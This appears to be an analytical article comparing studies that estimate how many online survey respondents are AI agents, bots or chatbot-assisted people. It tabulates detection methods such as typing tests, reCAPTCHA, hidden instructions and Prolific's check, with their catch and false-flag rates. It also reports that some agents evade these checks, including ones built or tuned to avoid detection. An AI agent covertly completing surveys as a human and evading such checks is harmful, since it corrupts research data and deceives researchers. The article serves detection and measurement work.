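| ChatGPT help with an answer | 1.0% | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users |
| Unusual typing or pasting | 1.5% | Respondents |
| Failure on a video question | 2% | Respondents |
| Failure on any of Zhang and colleagues' five tests | 6% | Respondents |
| Self-reported AI help on at least one study | 11–14% | Workers |
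| Suspicious IP addresses, 2024–25 | Up to about 40% | Respondents |

These figures differ by a factor of a thousand but don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues used their five tests to estimate the share of agents, but people can fail those tests too.

### Careless people

Prolific's trial also tested six other methods on the same people and agents.

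| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA, with a cutoff of 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |

A study that counted every failed attention check as an agent would report that 14% of respondents were agents, even on a platform with none. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any test that more than 16% of people failed in person, so ordinary carelessness probably explains little of their result.

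Combining tests may explain more of the disagreement. In the validation, none of the 211 people failed the typing test, and it caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew all the tests. For those agents, the other four tests therefore added little except five false positives among the 211 people. On Prolific, the same four tests added nine flags among 200 respondents, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates.

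Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra flags as evidence that no single test is enough. They are right if some agents on the platforms type like people. If none do, the typing test alone gives a better count, and its estimate of 1.5% for Prolific is close to Gordon and colleagues' 1% ceiling.

### Scripted bots

Gordon and colleagues think that most of the respondents they flagged on MTurk were scripted bots, because real AI agents did far better on the same survey. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, adds that these agents matched or beat the average person on nearly every quality measure. If Gordon and colleagues are right, the 11% to 16% is the share of respondents that were automated, and few of those may be AI agents.

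A script would probably fail Zhang and colleagues' typing test too, but it would be unlikely to answer an obscure question or follow a hidden instruction. Respondents who failed both kinds of test are therefore more likely to have used AI. Zhang and colleagues' published table gives only running totals as they add tests, but they have posted their data, so other researchers could count the respondents who failed both.

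Some suspicious respondents are people misrepresenting themselves, rather than bots or careless respondents. The Association for Psychological Science describes a CloudResearch study of MTurk respondents with a history of bad data. When asked to name pictured objects, 96% used Indian English words, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. That work ended in 2023, before AI agents were practical. It shows that many people were misrepresenting themselves on MTurk then, but it doesn't show who failed the tests in 2026.

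### Who took part

Both studies estimated false positives from people who were probably less likely than average to fail. Prolific chose people with its highest approval ratings, which risks spectrum bias. Zhang and colleagues' research assistants gave the survey in person, so respondents had little opportunity to consult a chatbot.

A high approval rating is also weak evidence that someone answers without AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Researchers even approved all 60 assisted submissions in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

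The choice of platforms doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Verasight says that Gordon and colleagues found almost no evidence of agents among its respondents, while 3.8% failed Zhang and colleagues' typing test. But only four people failed, so the difference is much less certain than the one on MTurk.

### Agents missing from the tests

Prolific's check may also miss some agents. If agents made up 12% of a platform's participants, about the share that failed the typing test on Qualtrics Panel, the check would have to miss 11 of every 12 agents to flag only 1% of participants. It caught every run in its trial, but the trial included only five agents: ChatGPT's, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and one that Prolific built to avoid detection.

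Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. They ran each of nine agents 40 times. Three of the agents combined a free browser extension with AI models small enough to run on a personal computer.

| Check | Caught in every run | Never caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logging attempts to paste | ChatGPT's agent, Perplexity Comet | The other seven |
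| reCAPTCHA, with a cutoff of 0.5 | Browser Use, Manus | Comet and two agents using the extension |
| One type of hidden instruction | All five agents using the extension | The other four |

Each of these checks alone would miss several agents completely, but the three together would catch every run. Rilla and colleagues don't report how often people fail the checks, so their results can't be used to correct a count.

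Zhang and colleagues suggest that they missed few agents, using a version of the argument that agents are too expensive for low-paid surveys. The three agents with local models weaken this argument because they cost only the electricity to run. The agent whose designer knew Zhang and colleagues' tests was never caught, although the designer didn't try to evade reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

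The cost is a good reason to doubt that many people were running such an agent for profit in 2026. That reason gets weaker as AI gets cheaper, and the cost wouldn't deter someone trying to influence a poll.

### Is the contamination "real and substantial"?

The wider dispute began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS). Westwood built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. He writes that AI fraud is probably occurring but that nobody has measured precisely how much.

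In February 2026, PNAS published a letter by Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, which suggested that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied with an audit of typing speed and pasting on one platform. In their title, they described AI contamination as "real and substantial".

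The letter relied on unusual response times as evidence of bots. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, compared those times with data collected offline and found no reason to suspect bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that its markers could not show that bots were present, but it maintained its warning because it had since built bots that could complete three typical experiments.

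In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood and Frederick's audit confused people who use AI with agents that complete surveys alone, and that the pair had not published their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. PNAS rejected the reply in May. One co-author, Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. Their distinction still matters, because pasting is better evidence of chatbot use than of an agent. Sehgal and colleagues add that one of the audit's projections assumed AI help in 4.4% of responses, more than four times the rate they observed.

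Westwood, in turn, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in Gordon and colleagues' result, and that outsiders could not verify it because Prolific had not given them access to its check. Prolific does offer the check to its customers, who can see flags in their own studies but not how the check works or how often it errs on other platforms. Prolific also promises customers twice their money back for each participant it flags, so it has a reason to keep flags rare. Westwood's objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that the check misses many agents. Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, who has not released his agent's code.

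Gordon told Retraction Watch that coverage of Westwood's paper had been "a bit hyperbolic". He replied more fully in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, saying that Westwood had shown that agents can complete surveys, but that no peer-reviewed study had found them doing so on a large scale. PNAS has since published a study by Zhang and colleagues, but it doesn't clearly show large-scale use of agents either, because it can't distinguish agents from people using chatbots.

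### Running both detectors on the same respondents

The most useful measurement would be to run Prolific's check and Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same respondents, preferably on a platform where many people fail the typing test. If the two methods gave similar totals, the studies probably disagree because their respondents differed. If the totals differed, each respondent's combination of results would help explain the failures.

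| Respondents who fail the typing test | Prolific's check | Hidden instructions and obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents like those already tested | Flags them | Often fail |
| Scripted bots | Flags them | Rarely fail |
| People using chatbots | Does not flag them | Often fail |
| People who type unusually | Does not flag them | Rarely fail |
| AI agents that Prolific's check misses | Does not flag them | Often fail |

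The same pattern would appear if people were using chatbots or if Prolific's check were missing agents. To tell these apart, researchers could invite a random sample of these respondents to a live video call, as CloudResearch has done with suspicious respondents. Some would refuse, but each person who joined and gave answers similar to their survey answers would be evidence that an agent hadn't completed that survey.

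Any Prolific customer could run a first version of this comparison now, because Zhang and colleagues' materials are public and Prolific's check works with common survey software. At the rates reported so far, about 120 of 2,000 respondents would fail at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and about one would trigger Prolific's check. Running the comparison on other platforms would require Prolific to let independent researchers use its check there.
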